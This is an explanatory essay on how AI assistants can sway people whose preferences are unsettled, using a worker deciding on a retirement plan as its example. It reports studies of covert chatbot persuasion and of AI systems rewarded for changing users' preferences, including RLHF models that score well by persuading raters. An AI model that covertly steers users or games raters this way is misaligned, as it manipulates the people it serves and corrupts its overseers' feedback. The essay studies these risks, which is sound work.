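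The facts about conspiracy theories mostly support one side, but Priya has reasons for either choice. The employer's contribution is a reason to join, and the two-year rule is a reason not to if she expects to move on soon. An assistant could sway her either way by choosing which to mention, without telling her anything false.

AI systems are also very good at supplying facts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat championship debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because it could produce more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than fixed messages from the same models. So a short page with the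 main considerations side by side would probably influence Priya less than a chat, though it couldn't answer her questions.

People may also be less guarded with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince it.

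The best evidence on everyday use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. The researchers conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

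That is reassuring about people who already have a view and are using a chatbot for something else. Priya has no view to defend and asked for help with the form, so her conversation would be closer to the open kind. Her answer could also depend on which assistant she uses, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found differences in persuasiveness among seven leading models.

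Warning people may help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing an intent to persuade made a chatbot less persuasive on British policy issues. In *Just the Facts*, though, a warning made no detectable difference. And if the assistant doesn't intend to persuade Priya, it has no such intent to disclose.

A more ambitious response is to help her deliberate, for example by asking how long she expects to stay and how she would manage on a smaller paycheck. In medicine, *decision aids* similarly describe the treatments and help patients work out what matters to them. A 2017 Cochrane review of 105 studies found that patients who used them knew more about their options and felt clearer about their values, though feeling clearer doesn't show that their choices will last.

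Deliberative polls, in which a random sample of the public discusses policy with the help of briefing materials and experts, offer some evidence on that. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a weekend at one called America in One Room. James Fishkin and colleagues reported that about a year afterwards, participants still differed from a control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. The researchers attributed this to greater civic engagement, so the result doesn't show that participants had settled views on each policy they discussed.

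A few minutes with a chatbot may achieve much less. Zaller and Feldman's respondents did not give more stable answers when they talked through a question first. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, and found no evidence that they could raise it. A view can also last without being carefully considered. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect of a deliberately one-sided conversation remained a month later.

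### Assistants that benefit from changing people's minds

So far the assistant has influenced Priya by accident, but training can also reward it for influencing her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who scores events using a function R_θ, which depends on a cognitive state θ that the AI can change.

In the main example, an AI can show conspiracy videos to a man named Bob. As he is now, Bob would score each showing at −100. The first video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at +100. If the AI stops showing him videos, he goes back to his old self. What the AI should do depends on which version of Bob it should listen to when the scores conflict.

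| What the AI maximizes | What it does to Bob |
|---|---|
| The total of his scores, each given at the time | Converts him if it has at least three steps (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100) |
| His score at the end, looking back | Converts him even if it has only one step |
| The total according to his starting preferences | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
| Improvement over doing nothing, according to every set of preferences he could come to have | Nothing |

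Carroll and colleagues compare eight such goals and find that each either rewards influence people might not want or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. They think RLHF, as developers usually apply it to chatbots, resembles the second row, because raters judge a reply after reading it. A model can then score well by persuading raters to like its reply.

Priya's case is harder than Bob's because she has no starting preferences for a rule to protect, while Bob has definite preferences at every moment, even though they change. The cautious rule in the last row also works less well for her. If the assistant does nothing, her situation still changes because the employer's form determines the outcome.

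Kanwal and Tran also think the cautious rule would recommend inaction too often. They accept that AI will influence people and propose limits on how. One is that the AI shouldn't add too much conflict between someone's short-term wants and long-term values. Another, which they call *reflective endorsement*, is that the person's later self should approve of what happened:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened up to time T, θ_T is the person's state at the end, D is how dissatisfied that later self is, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the developer will allow.

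The weakness is that Priya may later approve only because the assistant persuaded her, which is the same problem as in the second row of the table. Kanwal and Tran mention that a developer could check for approval over a longer period, which would detect influence that wears off. To detect influence that lasts, the developer would need to compare Priya with similar users whom the assistant had steered the other way. If they are as content with their choice as she is with hers, their approval doesn't show that either choice was right.

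### What economists recommend

Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy is good for people whose choices depend on framing. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a cautious rule that treats option x as better than option y for a person only if that person never chooses y when x is available, under any framing that counts.

Priya has sometimes chosen to join and sometimes to stay out, so by this rule neither option is better for her. The rule can still exclude some options. If the employer offers an otherwise identical plan with higher fees, and she would never pick it over the cheaper one, the assistant shouldn't pick it either. The rule never overrules a choice she would make, but it gives no guidance on the decision she needs help with.

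Bernheim and Rangel leave fewer preferences undefined by setting aside choices in which someone misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before crossing the road, but clearly don't want to be hit by a car. If Priya left the box empty because she thought the employer paid nothing, the assistant can disregard that choice.

They are warier of going with whichever option a person chooses most often, because the count depends on how many framings of each kind are included, and the rarest framing might be the clearest. Asking Priya which of her answers to trust doesn't settle it either, because her reply could also depend on how the assistant words the question.

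In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) object that this approach yields no information about the people whose choices follow the frame. They study a company with a retirement plan much like Priya's. When new workers had to sign up, 49.1% joined. After the company began enrolling them automatically, 85.9% stayed in.

Goldin and Reck assume that the two groups of workers were alike, that the form didn't change what anyone wanted, that people who would choose the same thing on either form want what they choose, and that nobody would join only if they had to sign up. It follows that 49.1% would join either way and 14.1% would stay out either way. Together these consistent workers are 63.2% of the total, and most of them want to join:

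49.1 / (49.1 + 14.1) = 77.7%

The other 36.8% go along with the form, as Priya does. About 71% of them would prefer to join if they want the same things as consistent workers of the same age, sex, race and pay. A different model, which assumes they go along with the form because they have little at stake, gives 56%. Either way, Goldin and Reck's approach favors enrolling Priya unless she expects to leave within two years, because workers likely to leave that soon were more inclined to stay out.

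But their model gives every worker a definite preference, and Priya may not have one. The 71% describes people who resemble her. It's a good reason to make joining the default, but it doesn't show that she wants to join. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that anyone who thinks inconsistent choosers have no preferences that matter should use only the 77.7% figure.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize the search for hidden preferences itself. Some economists treat framing effects as mistakes and try to work out what people would choose without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that these economists assume there is a rational agent trapped inside each person, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in one. Defenders usually reply that they can correct mistakes without assuming such an agent.

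The reply is convincing when there is a mistake to correct, such as not knowing about the employer's $600. It is less convincing when Priya understands the plan and still goes along with the form, because she may have no preference once the form's influence is removed. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to Bernheim and Rangel, since their rule is about choices, not what underlies them.

Sugden's alternative, in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, is to judge policies by the opportunities they give people. Godden's review of the book quotes him as saying that "more opportunity for that person is better than less". In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden holds that opportunity comes before welfare. An assistant that followed him would make it easy for Priya to join, stay out or change her mind later, without needing to know what she prefers.

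The economist Christian Schubert objects that people sometimes want fewer future options. Priya, for example, might like the plan because she can't spend the money. Sugden answers in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that such wishes are less common than Schubert suggests. A more practical difficulty is that the form is due, so Priya has to start either in the plan or out of it, however easy it is to switch later. The earlier figures suggest that many people stay where they start, and Priya misses the employer's contribution for as long as she stays out.

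### Acting as a good adviser would

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also rejects satisfying preferences as the goal. It argues that because preferences change over time and vary with context, a general assistant should instead meet the standards that suit its role, and that everyone affected should have a say in those standards.

An assistant can treat Priya well by such a standard even if she has no prior preference. A good financial adviser would tell her about the $600 and the two-year rule, ask how long she expects to stay, and disclose any payment from the company that runs the plan. If she still had no view, the adviser might suggest joining for now and set a date to revisit the decision.

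One objection is that people may have no settled view about the standards either. Many might answer differently depending on how they were asked whether an assistant should enroll people automatically. Standards can also be too vague to help. "Good adviser" could describe both an assistant that enrolls Priya and tells her afterwards and one that refuses to act without her consent. And companies that build assistants will want standards that suit their business. Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial incentives often conflict with users' well-being.

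The role-based approach still needs a detector, because a good adviser responds differently to a client who refuses and one who shrugs, and so must be able to tell them apart. The approach gives the adviser something sensible to do after recognizing a shrug. For Priya, it also fits well with the economists' advice. The experience of consistent workers supports joining as the starting point, and Sugden's concern for opportunity supports making it easy to leave.

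### Unstable answers in training data

Developers face a similar decision when they train on answers from many people. They can drop the unstable answers, give them less weight, or keep them all. The company's records show how much this choice matters if, for example, a model has to learn what share of workers want to join.

| Treatment of the workers who go along with the form | Share in favor of joining |
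|---|---|
| Keep them, when everyone has to sign up | 49% |
| Keep them, when enrollment is automatic | 86% |
| Keep them, with half on each form | 68% |
| Give them half weight, with half on each form | 71% |
| Estimate their views from similar consistent workers | 75% |
| Drop them | 78% |

Keeping every answer is the worst policy when everyone saw the same form, because the form then determines more than a third of the data. Using both forms equally removes the bias toward either form but pulls the result toward 50%. Goldin and Reck point out that randomly varying the wording of a referendum would have the same effect and could defeat a proposal that needs more than a simple majority.

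Dropping the unstable answers avoids this but changes whose views count. In the company's data, groups with more consistent workers also had a larger share who wanted to join, so the workers who remained were not typical of the rest. Something similar probably happens with feedback data. In Ghafouri and colleagues' simulation, a filter for inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts. Similarly, survey respondents with less education are more likely to choose a "no opinion" option. A developer who drops unstable answers may therefore train the model mostly on the views of people who are used to giving opinions.

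As a compromise, the developer can give less weight to answers that may reflect undefined preferences. If u is the detector's estimated probability that a preference is undefined, the developer can multiply that answer's effect on training by 1 − u. Daniel's choice between the two care-home replies would then count for little, while his firm views on other questions would keep their full weight. This weighting is much better than removing Daniel from the dataset. The developer can also check whether some groups have lost more weight than others and, if so, recruit more people from those groups or scale their remaining answers back up. Scaling up has the same weakness as Goldin and Reck's estimate, because it assumes that the settled members of a group are representative of the unsettled ones.

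Lowering the weights reduces a bias that all the answers share, but doesn't remove it. Always showing the direct reply first can cause such a bias, so the developer should balance the order of the replies before adjusting any weights.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose Priya left the box empty at her last job because her religion forbids earning interest, and left it ticked at the job before only because she didn't notice it. Her record looks just as inconsistent, but she has a firm view. If the assistant treats that view as missing and enrolls her, it is paternalistically overruling a view it doesn't know about.

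The opposite mistake is to assume that someone has a preference when they have none. If the assistant reads the ticked box as Priya's decision, whoever designed the form has decided for her. A company that runs retirement plans and earns a fee on each account would have good reason to tick the box in advance.

How sure the assistant needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let K be the cost of setting aside a real view, and L the cost of acting on an answer that only reflects the form. Setting the answer aside has the lower expected cost when:

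u × L > (1 − u) × K, or u > K / (K + L)

If overruling Priya is nine times as bad as letting the form decide, the assistant should set her answer aside only when u is above 90%, so the detector's 85% isn't enough. A flag alone from the detector in the earlier example would fall well short, because only about 64% of its flags were correct, or 27% when undefined preferences were rare.

A flag can justify asking Priya about the plan with much less certainty than it would take to justify choosing for her. If an unnecessary question is only a tenth as bad as letting the form decide, and asking would prevent that mistake, the threshold for asking falls to about 9%. The assistant shouldn't keep asking, however, because repeated questions are annoying and could make someone with a real view less sure of it.

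The two mistakes also differ in how easy they are to detect. If the assistant tells Priya that it has set her answer aside, and why, she can object if she does have a view. Someone who never had a view has no reason to complain when the design of a form determines their choice. The same form may also push thousands of people in the same direction, so these mistakes won't cancel out. The developer has to look for them by giving different users different versions of the form and comparing the outcomes.
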